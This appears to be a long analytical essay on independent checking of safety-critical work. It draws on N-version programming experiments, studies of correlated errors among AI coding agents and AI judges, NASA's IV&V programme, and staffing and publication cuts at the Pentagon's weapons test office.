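Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an early advocate of the method, and some of his former students attacked the experiment, saying that the program was too small, that the students had followed no rigorous development process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also found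 no evidence that a later UCLA experiment, which the critics cited against them, had tested for independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had studied 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one UCLA favoured, and found that their failures were not independent either.

The objection about size is stronger. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not claim that extra versions were useless. A single program failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, while a group of three that voted failed on about 0.004 per cent. They found that engineers who assumed the versions would fail independently would expect too much from the extra ones. This finding also counts against the expectation in IEEE's standard that two independent sources will rarely make similar errors.

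### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

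Using different companies' products often made no difference. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different agent systems, where each program had failed at least once. In 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

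Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. More than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. A second analysis is much better at correcting mistakes that are unusual to one team than mistakes that both teams make.

### Nine AI judges worth two

Evaluators now often use AI models to grade the answers of other models, and some use a panel of several models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had already judged each example. Kohli converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

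effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is zero when the errors are unrelated and one when identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

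The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent as panels of models, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

These were short language exercises, and several of the models were already old in 2026. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar with another panel, whose ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier models. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

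Shared errors also make weak models look better when another model judges them. The judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. An institute that grades a developer's model with another model from that developer risks overrating it.

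### What a reviewer takes from the developer's list

The formula for two teams assumes that whether one team misses a given route does not affect whether the other misses it. A reviewer who starts from the developer's threat model breaks this assumption, because she tends to keep thinking about the dangers it already lists.

In the example with 100 routes, the developer misses about four of the 80 easier ones. A fresh team would find nearly all of those four, since it misses each with a probability of 0.05. If reading the developer's incomplete list raised that probability to 0.5, the team would miss about two of the four. The list would also help the team with routes it might have overlooked, but the developer has already found those.

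The later UCLA experiment gives indirect evidence for this effect. Its programmers worked from a 64-page specification that included how to do the calculations. According to the UCLA researchers, whom Knight and Leveson quote, the programmers generally followed the diagrams from top to bottom, which made their programs more alike. The researchers also compared results partway through each calculation, which limited which steps the programmers could combine. A government that made every threat model follow one template, so that officials could compare them line by line, might similarly suppress differences between them.

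### What to make different, and when to compare

An institute should choose how its analysts differ from the developer's according to what the developer is likely to find hard. Machine-learning researchers hired from a rival company may have the same blind spots as the developer's own. For the invented company's office model, a fraud investigator or someone who runs a firm's email system would be more likely to think of the inbox. Littlewood and colleagues similarly support having people with different expertise review a program's requirements.

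Using different data can help the two teams avoid missing the same things, just as aircraft carry instruments based on different physical principles so that one problem is less likely to affect them all. The company knows how its customers use the model, while a government may have police reports and secret intelligence about how criminals break into firms. If both teams work only from published research and the company's logs, they will tend to overlook whatever those sources omit.

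The company started its analysis with an unskilled criminal and asked what he would need from the model. The institute could instead start with the firm's passwords and list every way they could get out. It should then test those routes with methods that are likely to catch what the company's miss. If the company relies on automated tests graded by an AI model, the institute could have people attack a working copy of the office system and grade the results themselves.

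The institute should write its own threat model before it reads the developer's. It will first need the developer to tell it what the model can do, which tools the model can use and who will have access, but it can get these facts without seeing the developer's list of dangers. Once the institute has recorded its own list, the two sides should exchange lists and explain the differences. In an earlier software project that Knight and Leveson describe, engineers compared two independently written specifications and repaired the faults this revealed before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications in different languages, and Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence "syntactic only". The same would be true of a threat model that the institute produced by rewriting the developer's in its own format.

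Keeping the teams apart can make some mistakes harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the separation would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in requirements. An institute can reduce this problem by keeping the teams apart only until each has written its list.

After the exchange, a route that appears on only one list should stay in the analysis until someone has tested it, because the calculation above counts a route as caught when either team finds it. If the developer can dismiss every route that its own analysts did not think of, the second analysis adds nothing.

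The institute can also learn something about shared blind spots from later events. Whenever a new kind of attack comes to light, it can check whether the attack was on its own list, the developer's, both or neither. This will work better for password theft than for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide many cases. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA's Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that, for programs that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

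## What the two offices found that builders had missed

Evidence of how much NASA's analysts and the Pentagon test office have added in practice has to come from their own cases, because experiments with student programmers can't show it. A finding counts in an office's favour if it was important, the builder had missed it or kept quiet about it, and somebody then acted on it. Few published cases clearly meet all three conditions. The best-documented NASA cases are spacecraft that failed, and for most of them it is unclear how much the analysts had examined beforehand.

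### The satellite that went without

TDRS-K is one of the satellites that relay communications for NASA's missions in low Earth orbit. In 2009 NASA identified its software as a candidate for IV&V, but the analysts never examined it because funding ran short. No rule required the project's managers to record this gap in a risk database or address it, but they arranged extra checks. The people who did these checks were technically independent of the software's developers but not managerially or financially independent, so the NASA Office of Inspector General did not count their work as IV&V.

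In orbit, the satellite's flight software let gyro noise interfere with its operations. A gyro helps a spacecraft work out which way it is pointing when it can't use the Earth's gravity or a star. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send up a software change.

The auditors wrote that there was "no certainty" that the NASA programme would have found the fault. They confirmed that the programme listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function, and that its analysts could have examined the software controlling the gyro. But the analysts would also have had to ask what a noisy signal would do, and then persuade the project to change the code.

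The case is even weaker evidence for managerial and financial independence. Technically independent people checked the satellite's software, and the fault still reached orbit. A separate manager and budget would have helped only if the project had steered the checkers away from the gyro or left them too little money to examine it, and the auditors reported neither problem.

The auditors criticised the project for not recording the fault in its risk database, which meant that engineers planning a similar gyro system could not learn from it. NASA agreed to make projects that go without IV&V assess and document the risk. TDRS-L, the next satellite in the series, was one of the four projects that qualified for IV&V in the 2014 financial year but received no funding for it.

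### Two losses at Mars

NASA lost two Mars missions in the autumn of 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter failed to enter orbit on 23 September, and Mars Polar Lander failed on 3 December along with two small probes, according to the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA set up after the losses.

The orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to counter the turning effect of sunlight on its lopsided solar panel. Ground software calculated how hard each firing had pushed the spacecraft, but gave the result in English units instead of metric. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators thought each push was less than a quarter of its real strength. The orbiter arrived at Mars lower than they had estimated.

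The NASA board that investigated the loss wrote that it was "not clear" that anyone had done IV&V on the ground software. No one appeared to have tested that software from end to end, either. Ken Costello explains in *NASA Independent Verification and Validation Lessons Learned on the Mars Exploration Rover* that the Fairmont facility began to support more robotic missions only in 2000, and that the rovers launched in 2003 were among the first interplanetary missions to receive IV&V. The two spacecraft lost in 1999 therefore probably received little or none.

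Stephen Cole (2001) made a stronger claim in *Space*, a short item on a military news site. He wrote, without giving a source, that neither probe had gone through this check and that the facility had since found 15 potentially fatal errors in their software. Even if the number is right, analysts who know a spacecraft has been lost will search harder, and call an error fatal more readily, than analysts working through a routine list before launch.

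In April 1999, within about a week of receiving usable files, the orbiter's navigators noticed that the data were anomalous. They handled the discrepancy by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems. They also had limited evidence, because they could directly measure only movement towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line.

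Better evidence was available from the spacecraft, which calculated the effect of each firing and sent the figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing the two sets of figures early on might have exposed the mistake in the units. It also blamed the lack of a rigorous, independent review of the navigation. For the lander, which was already on its way, it recommended comparing the main navigation method with several others. This was in effect a call for a second analysis. For the orbiter, such an analysis could have used different data, with someone required to explain any disagreement.

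The lander failed for another reason. Its legs probably produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software was not designed to ignore them, as Graham Warwick reported in an aerospace magazine. Testers had not seen the signals because the touchdown sensors were miswired. Engineers at Lockheed Martin, the builder, discovered the software problem only after the loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. Thomas Young, who led the assessment team, said the necessary programming changes were relatively simple.

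NASA's analysts now routinely ask how software will respond under adverse conditions, such as a false touchdown signal. But the lander's own builder found the fault once it had a reason to look. The case supports having someone whose job is to look for such faults before launch. It is less clear that this person must work for a different organisation, although an insider would have faced strong pressure to keep quiet. The assessment team found that managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the missions, believed they could not ask for more money. It also described NASA headquarters as interested only in good news, so an outside analyst might also have struggled to get a warning heard.

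### Starliner's clock

In December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew, to test it before it carried astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule copied the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, which left its clock 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews. It therefore missed the engine burn that should have put it on course for the station, and returned to Earth after two days.

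The mistake prompted Boeing and NASA to review the software for other phases of the flight while the capsule was still in orbit. They found a second error, in the software that controlled the thrusters on the service module, the part that Starliner discards before re-entry. According to The Space Review, Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, said that without a correction the thrusters would have fired wrongly as the module separated, "with the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure". Engineers fixed the error before the capsule came down.

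Douglas Loverro, the head of human exploration at NASA, admitted that "our NASA oversight was insufficient" on Starliner, according to Insurance Journal's *NASA Says Software Errors May Have Doomed Boeing Starliner Flight Test* (2020). NASA also promised to improve its IV&V on the project, which implies that it had done some. It did not say whether the analysts had examined the clock or thruster software before launch. Either they examined it and missed two serious errors in a spacecraft meant to carry people, or their method of choosing what to examine left out two functions that could each ruin a flight. Both possibilities count against NASA's independent checking, but the remedy depends on which is right.

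Boeing's own testing was also at fault. Before the launch, Boeing sent electronics loaded with the flight software to the rocket company's facility in Denver to test how the rocket and capsule would work together. Aerospace America reported that investigators later questioned how thorough the prelaunch tests had been. A joint team from NASA and Boeing drew up 61 corrective actions for the two errors, including more realistic tests of the software over an entire flight. NASA decided to place staff alongside Boeing's programmers, audit the test scripts, and carry out more audits of the flight software. Its analysts later worked on Starliner's second uncrewed test.

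As with the lander, the builder's engineers helped to find a serious error once they had reason to suspect one, this time within two days. They had the necessary skills, code and test equipment before launch, but did not suspect an error. An outside checker is one way to raise that suspicion, although whatever checking NASA did on Starliner did not raise it.

### What the analysts reported on flights that succeeded

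Successful missions ought to provide the best evidence in the analysts' favour, but most of what is available consists of totals.

Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, studied the Shuttle's independent checks using records from the software's developer and from the company that checked it. The NASA programme paid for part of the study. The checkers opened a tracking report for every possible problem and closed it in one of three ways. They could agree with the developer that the problem was not an error, sometimes because the code did the right thing by a different method from the one specified. If the problem threatened a mission's safety, they made sure the developer logged it as a fault to repair. If it was a real error but not dangerous on the next flight, they passed it on as a change for a later version.

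Almost half of the reports ended as proposals for later changes. Deferring changes was reasonable for the Shuttle, since any change to working code could introduce a new error, but some proposals stayed unresolved for more than 3,000 days. Many of the remaining reports closed with no action, so the checkers caught far fewer serious faults than the number of reports suggests. The checkers spent most of their effort evaluating the developer's test results and usually did not run their own tests. Their approval still mattered, because NASA required them to confirm before a flight that every critical issue had been dealt with.

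Zelkowitz and Rus concluded that the checks had been successful and beneficial. The committee that persuaded NASA to keep the checks had reached a similar conclusion without counting what they had caught. In the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), the committee explained that it had been told to consider only whether the work was needed, not how well Intermetrics, the company doing it, had performed. It called this restriction difficult because the argument for continuing depended partly on what the company could do. Its conclusion that the process was inadequate without outside checks was therefore a judgement about gaps in the process, and does not show that Intermetrics had filled them.

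More recently, the NASA programme reported in *Economic Output, Education, and More* that it "identified, mitigated and closed" 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects in the 2022 financial year. Of those risks, 21 directly concerned software assurance. The total covers "internal and external risks", so some may have concerned the programme's own work rather than a spacecraft. NASA did not say how many of the 26 the developers already knew about, or what would have happened to the missions if the risks had not been addressed. The same announcement credits the programme with $139.2 million of economic output in West Virginia, but that figure does not depend on what the analysts found.

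### A return of 83 to one

In 2006 the programme claimed that its work had saved NASA $1.6 billion in one year, or nearly a tenth of the agency's budget. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Rocket science and big money*, reconstructs the calculation:

1. The programme counted 2,239 severe issues that its analysts had raised on the Shuttle and on science missions over several years.
2. It multiplied each issue by a weight, according to how early the analysts had raised it. The 794 issues raised at the requirements stage each received a weight of 200, on the theory that a fault costs 200 times as much to fix in flight as in the requirements. Issues raised later received smaller weights. The total came to 186,505.
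3. It divided 186,505 by 2,239, which gives an average weight of about 83.
4. It treated 83 as the number of dollars saved for each dollar spent, and multiplied it by the $19 million that it had spent on analysts that year.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. An average weight depends on when the analysts raised their issues, not on how many they raised. If they had found a tenth as many in the same proportions, the average would still have been 83 and the claimed saving would still have been $1.6 billion. If NASA had doubled the analysts' budget and they had found nothing more, the claimed saving would have doubled. To calculate a real saving, the programme would have needed to know what the faults cost to fix, but it had only counted issues.

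The weights also assume that nobody else would have found the faults before the flight. If the developers would have caught each one at the next stage of their own work, the average weight falls from 83 to less than 3.

*An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (2012), by the consultant Bob Hunt, found the same assumption in most other studies. Hunt reported that a 2008 NASA study had found returns between 1.5 and 12. The NASA team could not identify a common way to calculate them, and even case studies that used the same method produced different results. Two of the three further studies Hunt listed had a co-author from Titan Systems, a contractor based at the Fairmont facility. People with a financial interest in the result therefore helped choose the assumptions that determine it, although this doesn't by itself make the calculations wrong.

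The value of outside checking depends heavily on what the developers would have found for themselves, as Hunt's own calculation shows. He supposed that outside checking costs as much as the developer's internal testing, or 30 per cent of the cost of development, so checking 1,000 lines of code costs as much as writing another 300. He also supposed that fixing a fault after the software enters use costs as much as writing 100 lines. On those figures, the checkers pay for themselves if they catch three faults in every 1,000 lines. Hunt assumed that delivered software contains seven to ten faults per 1,000 lines, so the checking appears well worth its cost.

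If the developer's testers would have caught the same faults before delivery, each repair would cost as much as ten lines instead of 100, by the rule of thumb Hunt used. The checkers would have to catch 30 faults per 1,000 lines to pay for themselves, at least three times as many as he assumed the delivered software would contain. Hunt still concluded that IV&V is worth the cost, especially where lives are at stake.

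NASA's *ROI Example* uses openly hypothetical numbers. A program has 100 faults, and each costs $1,000 to fix in testing or $10,000 in flight. Developers find 75 of them in testing. If the other 25 appear in flight, the repairs cost $325,000 in total. If independent testers find 15 of those 25 in testing, the total falls to $190,000, a saving of $135,000 not counting the testers' pay. But if the developers would have found ten of those 15 with a little more work, the saving drops to $45,000.

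In at least one study, the Software Engineering Laboratory applied IV&V to two medium-sized projects for software that calculates how spacecraft move, then compared their productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance with those of two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the outside checks neither helped the process nor improved the product in these cases. With only two projects in each group, differences between the teams could easily hide a real benefit, and the projects were not the large, dangerous missions for which NASA now requires IV&V. The study is still a useful check on estimates that assume a benefit without measuring it.

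### What combat trials added

At the Pentagon, credit for finding a fault is harder to assign, because the services run most of the trials that the test office oversees. The clearest evidence that realistic testing found faults the builders had missed comes from the office's study of delays, which included 17 programmes whose faults appeared only in operational testing. This is weaker evidence for the office itself, since the services' own testers might have found the same faults without a civilian director. The office also chose programmes that were already late, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens to weapons in general.

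In the dispute over the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft, the office discovered little, because the Navy already knew that the sensor was missing. The office did tell Congress plainly that the aircraft could not yet do everything the Navy had bought it to do, but this probably did little to get the sensor fitted sooner, since the Navy already planned to fit it.

GAO judged the office's concerns valid in its disputes over the Army's assault bridge and the F-35 fighter, but this shows only that the office had valid reasons for testing, not that the tests found faults. By winning the argument over the F-35, the office secured test conditions that were more likely to expose weaknesses in the aircraft, which was a success whatever the test found.

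The Army kept buying the Patriot PAC-3 missile after its disappointing operational test. Perhaps the Army was right that an imperfect missile was better than none. It could make that choice knowing the missile's faults, and that knowledge was of some benefit to the commanders who used the missile. But if testing is meant to stop the Pentagon from buying weapons before they meet their requirements, it failed in this case.

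Congress has also been concerned about what builders choose to report. In 1986 it gave the office a role in live-fire testing after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Military Times. An office that merely repeated the Army's conclusions would not have helped. The Bradley allegations came before the office had this role, so they are not an example of what it found.

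### Counting failures that never happened

People usually can't see what a good finding prevented. Suppose NASA's analysts notice that a probe's software will restart its engine burn from the beginning if the computer fails halfway through. The developer corrects the design, and the probe enters orbit as planned. If the analysts instead miss the fault and the probe is lost, there will be an inquiry and a public report. Readers can therefore learn much more from published cases about what checkers missed, or never examined, than about what they prevented.

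NASA chooses missions for IV&V where a failure is most likely or would do the most harm, so comparing them with missions that did not receive it would be misleading. If 100 dangerous missions each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious software failure and the analysts halve that chance, about five will fail. Among 100 simple missions with a 2 per cent chance of failure and no outside analysis, about two will fail. A direct comparison would suggest that the analysts more than double the risk, even though they halve it. The Pentagon has the same difficulty, since its test office concentrates on expensive and troubled weapons.

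A fair comparison needs two similar groups, only one of which has IV&V. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes a small experiment of this kind with two groups of developers, paid for by NASA's Langley Research Center. NASA could not afford to do the same with space telescopes. It would also need about 430 missions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. In 2014 it identified 17 projects that needed IV&V. At 17 new missions a year, filling both groups would take about 50 years, and NASA would have to withhold IV&V from half the missions that needed it.

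NASA's budget has occasionally produced something closer to a natural experiment. In 2014 extra money from Congress allowed the programme to examine four more projects, including the OSIRIS-REx asteroid probe and the InSight Mars lander, but it still could not examine four others that qualified. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should resemble each other more than dangerous projects resemble simple ones. But eight projects are far too few to show a difference in rare failures, and managers of projects below the cut-off may arrange other checks, as TDRS-K's did.

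The offices could learn more from their findings than from whether missions succeeded or failed. For each finding, they would need to record the date, the likely consequence, whether the developer had already listed the problem, and what the developer changed. The Shuttle's tracking reports contained much of this. A reader could then count the serious problems that only the outsiders had raised and that someone corrected. The count would still overstate the offices' contribution, because the developer would have found some of these problems a month later. But it would be based on faults in real software, which the calculation behind the claimed return of 83 to one did not require.

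## Whether the two offices kept their money, staff and freedom to publish

The NASA programme has not had enough money to help every project that qualified. The Pentagon test office lost most of its civilian posts through one order in May 2025, and 14 months later it took 25 years of reports off its public website.

### Projects that NASA's analysts never reached

In 2003 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had not given the Fairmont programme a complete list of its software projects. The programme was supposed to identify projects that might need IV&V and tell their managers to work out how much they needed. It could not do this for projects it did not know about, and the auditors warned that this could harm mission-critical software. NASA agreed to act, and by 2014 its chief engineer was collecting an inventory from every NASA location.

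Money was now the main limit. NASA selected 17 projects for the 2014 financial year, but the president's budget would have paid for only nine. Congress added $7.8 million, which covered four more, including a probe to study the Sun. The four left out were the communications satellite TDRS-L and three satellites for measuring soil moisture, ice and the Earth's gravity.

The NASA Office of Inspector General published the programme's spending for 2013 and NASA's plans for later years, in millions of dollars:

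| Financial year | Facilities and operations | Analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, spent | 12.3 | 25.2 | 37.5 |
| 2014, budgeted | 13.6 | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| 2015, planned | 12.3 | 18.7 | 31.0 |
| 2018, planned | 13.0 | 18.0 | 31.0 |

In 2013, a third of the money went to facilities and operations. The plan would cut the total by $8.1 million between 2014 and 2018, with $7.5 million of that coming from analysis. The building would cost nearly as much to run no matter how few projects the analysts examined.

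The programme may have avoided this cut or recovered from it, since its staff later grew. But part of its budget came from clients who paid for extra work, so the growth doesn't prove that NASA maintained the programme's core funding.

### Paying for the building in Fairmont

Under the 1992 grant, West Virginia University's research corporation was to pay for the upkeep of the Fairmont building, so NASA did not have to cover the running costs. In June 1993, while the building was still under construction, a university official wrote to ask Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan of West Virginia for help in getting NASA to pay them. NASA signed the first agreement to do so in July. The auditors could not establish whether either politician had intervened.

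Over the next 20 years NASA paid the corporation $82.8 million to run the building, more than the programme's entire budget for two years. Although NASA did not own the building, it paid $993,000 for a new roof, including $145,000 for a consultant. The corporation added 26 per cent to the price of many purchases it made for NASA. For example, it charged NASA an extra $2,842 on $10,930 of ham for a students' day in the park.

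In 2013 NASA paid $3.41 million to run the building, where about 47 of the programme's staff worked, and $556,128 to rent space next door for about 144 contractors. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first includes space leased to other tenants. The auditors still estimated that NASA could save $8.1 million over four years by moving everyone next door, or $9.7 million by moving the civil servants to Goddard in Maryland. The university was not interested in negotiating lower charges.

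The extra $7.8 million from Congress had paid for four projects, or about $2 million each. At that price, the larger saving would have paid for roughly one more project a year. The building therefore made the shortage worse, but even without it, NASA would have left out some projects.

NASA could give those projects a waiver. In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside committee that reports to NASA and Congress, asked for a formal waiver process and said that NASA should record its reasons for accepting each risk. NASA's new guidance created the process but did not explicitly require a record of those reasons. A manager could therefore get a valid waiver because the money had run out, leaving engineers elsewhere with no record of what might go wrong. NASA promised to fix this by June 2015.

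### Four counts of the Pentagon's staff

Published figures for the size of the Pentagon's test office before the cuts range from 82 to 126 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) explains part of the difference by reporting that only 106 of the office's 126 authorised civilian posts were filled. A defence official gave a lower headcount in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. A GAO table of authorised posts by division adds up to 89.

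| Source | What it counts | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Warren's office, citing GAO | Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Breaking Defense | Filled civilian posts | 106 | Not stated |
| GAO, table by division | Authorised civilian posts in the listed divisions | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Defense News | People in the office | 82 civilians and 12 military | Not stated |

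The totals of 126 and 89 are both supposed to be authorised posts. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategy, policy and emerging technology. GAO's table lists neither by its old name, so their posts may account for some of the difference of 37. They probably don't account for all of it, because the table lists 14 posts in May 2025 for a space and strategic division that the reorganisation created, and some of those may have come from the abolished directorates. The civilian figures of 106 and 82 could differ because people left before the order, or because the two sources count different groups.

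The loss was severe by all four counts. The cut to 30 removed 76 per cent of the 126 authorised posts, or 63 per cent of the civilians in the lowest count. Staffing later partly recovered to 45, about a third of the authorised number. Military Times gives that figure for September 2025 and GAO's table gives it for January 2026, so the office may have stopped growing in between.

Hegseth's order also ended contractor support within seven days. The office issued six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October 2025. In November, a temporary spending law halted such cuts across the government.

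Some divisions regained far more of their posts than others. The cyber division fell from ten posts to five and was back up to nine by January 2026. The land warfare division, which would oversee the Army's invented armoured vehicle, fell from 19 posts to four and recovered to only five.

The reorganisation also abolished the office's deputy director positions. The deputies had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. Their work went to action officers, who also kept their own programmes. In its letter, Senator Warren's office quotes GAO's finding that the old deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with military leaders. They had also kept the office running when administrations and directors changed. An action officer who wants night fighting added to a test plan now has fewer senior colleagues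 to back her up if a general objects.

### A shorter list and more work for each person

The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, according to GAO. It then fell by 35 per cent, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. GAO's yearly figures show that 173 programmes were left after the removals, although Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number in May 2025, before the removals. POGO reports a similar fall, from 251 to 152. The office revises its list during the year, so POGO may have compared editions from different dates.

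The staff cuts did not cause the whole drop in the number of programmes under oversight. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled some, and others had merged. The office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight, but having only a quarter of its old posts gave it a reason to decide that. GAO's published figures don't show how many programmes were removed for each reason. Warren and Norcross have asked Hegseth how much the staff cuts contributed and whether the services or arms manufacturers helped choose which programmes to remove.

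The director can shorten the oversight list somewhat, because the law doesn't require the office to oversee every programme on it, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. When Warren asked Amy Henninger, then the nominee for director, whether she would add programmes at Congress's request, she promised only to review the suggestions, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

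The list of programmes is shorter, but each remaining member of staff has more to do. In 2024 the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes, it had nearly six per post at 30 posts and almost four per post at 45. These ratios understate each action officer's workload because some of the posts are administrative.

Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one area where expertise was missing. An expert on ships who reads a test plan for a radar jammer may not notice that the simulated enemy radar uses an outdated signal. During the roughly two months when the office lacked proper access to IDA's test data, some officers were trying to cover for colleagues who had left. The office then had less space secure enough for classified work, which made classified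 programmes harder to oversee.

Action officers have an interest in saying their office needs more people, but the figures on posts and programmes support their claim. The harm to troops is less certain. GAO identified no actual case, but a fault that nobody documents may take years to show up in combat.

### Congress's instructions and the next budget

Congress replied in December 2025 with section 904 of the annual defence authorisation act, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office. The U.S. Code's *10 USC 139* already required the director to have "sufficient professional staff", but that had not stopped Hegseth. Neither requirement gives a number, and in June 2026 the office was still working out how many people its workload required.

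A second part of section 904 bars the secretary from closing, merging, transferring or weakening seven named testing activities until 30 September 2027, according to PolicyRisk. They include the Cyber Assessment Program and TETRA, the team that studies foreign weapons and checks the stand-ins for them. The secretary must also give the director enough money and staff to maintain all seven. To make an exception, the secretary must send Congress a plan and wait 30 days. Congress thus protected some of the office's specialist work, including the work closest to parallel threat modelling, more clearly than it protected the action officers who review ordinary test plans.

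The Pentagon's request for 2027 would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Hegseth's order left the office with about 20 per cent of its old funding. If the new cut applies to that reduced budget, the office would keep about 7 per cent of its old funding. If it applies to the budget before 2025, the office would keep about a third, more than it had after the order.

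Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is already failing to meet section 904. GAO was more cautious. It asked Congress to consider whether the director has enough authority to set staffing, whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data so that the office no longer depends on a contractor's. Such a store would have kept the data available when the contract stopped.

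Congress has taken up some of this in its defence bills for 2027. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. That bill has a section on the office's deputy directors, whose rank was one of GAO's concerns. The Senate's bill, *S. 4784* (2026), which its armed services committee sent to the full Senate in June, has a section on an alternative route for testing. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text before either section could become law.

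### Twenty-five years of reports behind a card

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon gives to military personnel, officials and some contractors. Henninger, by then the director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*.

The oversight list also became harder for the public to see. Before the removal, DOT&E's *Publications* page offered the public a list dated 14 May 2026 and kept a weekly version for holders of an access card. By August the page linked only to a list that required the card. DOT&E had still published its *2025 Annual Report* after the staff cuts, so the withdrawal was a separate decision and not an automatic result of the cuts.

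The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. This concern is reasonable because software can connect remarks across thousands of pages far faster than a person can. For example, one report may mention that a radar overheats and another that a ship depends on it.

But removing the links did little to protect what was already public. On 17 August anyone with their addresses could still open the files on the Pentagon's website, and POGO put links to its collection online. Foreign governments had also had up to 25 years to copy the files. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for future reports, though a defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public would be able to read them.

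Critics also say the removal is illegal. POGO cites a law requiring the Pentagon to post online any report it must submit to Congress. Unlike section 139, that law directly addresses publication. Military Times quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense as saying Congress would have less information to work with. But Congress should still receive the reports, so the greater loss is to journalists, voters and outside specialists who might notice something congressional staff had missed.

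The Pentagon has restricted the reports before. It took them off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but reporters and the public could still get printed copies, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Tom Christie, who directed the office from July 2001 to January 2005, recalled the reasoning as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He later favoured putting the reports back online and pointed out that the law already let the office keep sensitive material in a classified version.

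In December 2021, under President Biden, the office planned to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information, a label for non-secret material that the government does not release freely. The Pentagon abandoned the plan after a public backlash. A year later, Congress changed the law to require that the version the director sends it alongside a restricted report be free of such controls as well as unclassified. The change did not require the office to post that version on its website, which made the 2026 argument possible.

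The Pentagon also used this label against GAO. In July 2026 it refused to approve public release of GAO's yearly F-35 report, saying the entire report was controlled information. A GAO official said this had not happened before in two decades of F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). The test office's critics rely heavily on GAO for evidence about the cuts, so limits on GAO's reports could make future losses harder to document.

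Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become much less informative about which weapons were succeeding or failing. If he is right, the office had become less frank before it lost its public website. Even so, readers can compare two years of cautious reports and ask why a problem in the first is missing from the second.

### Which protections held

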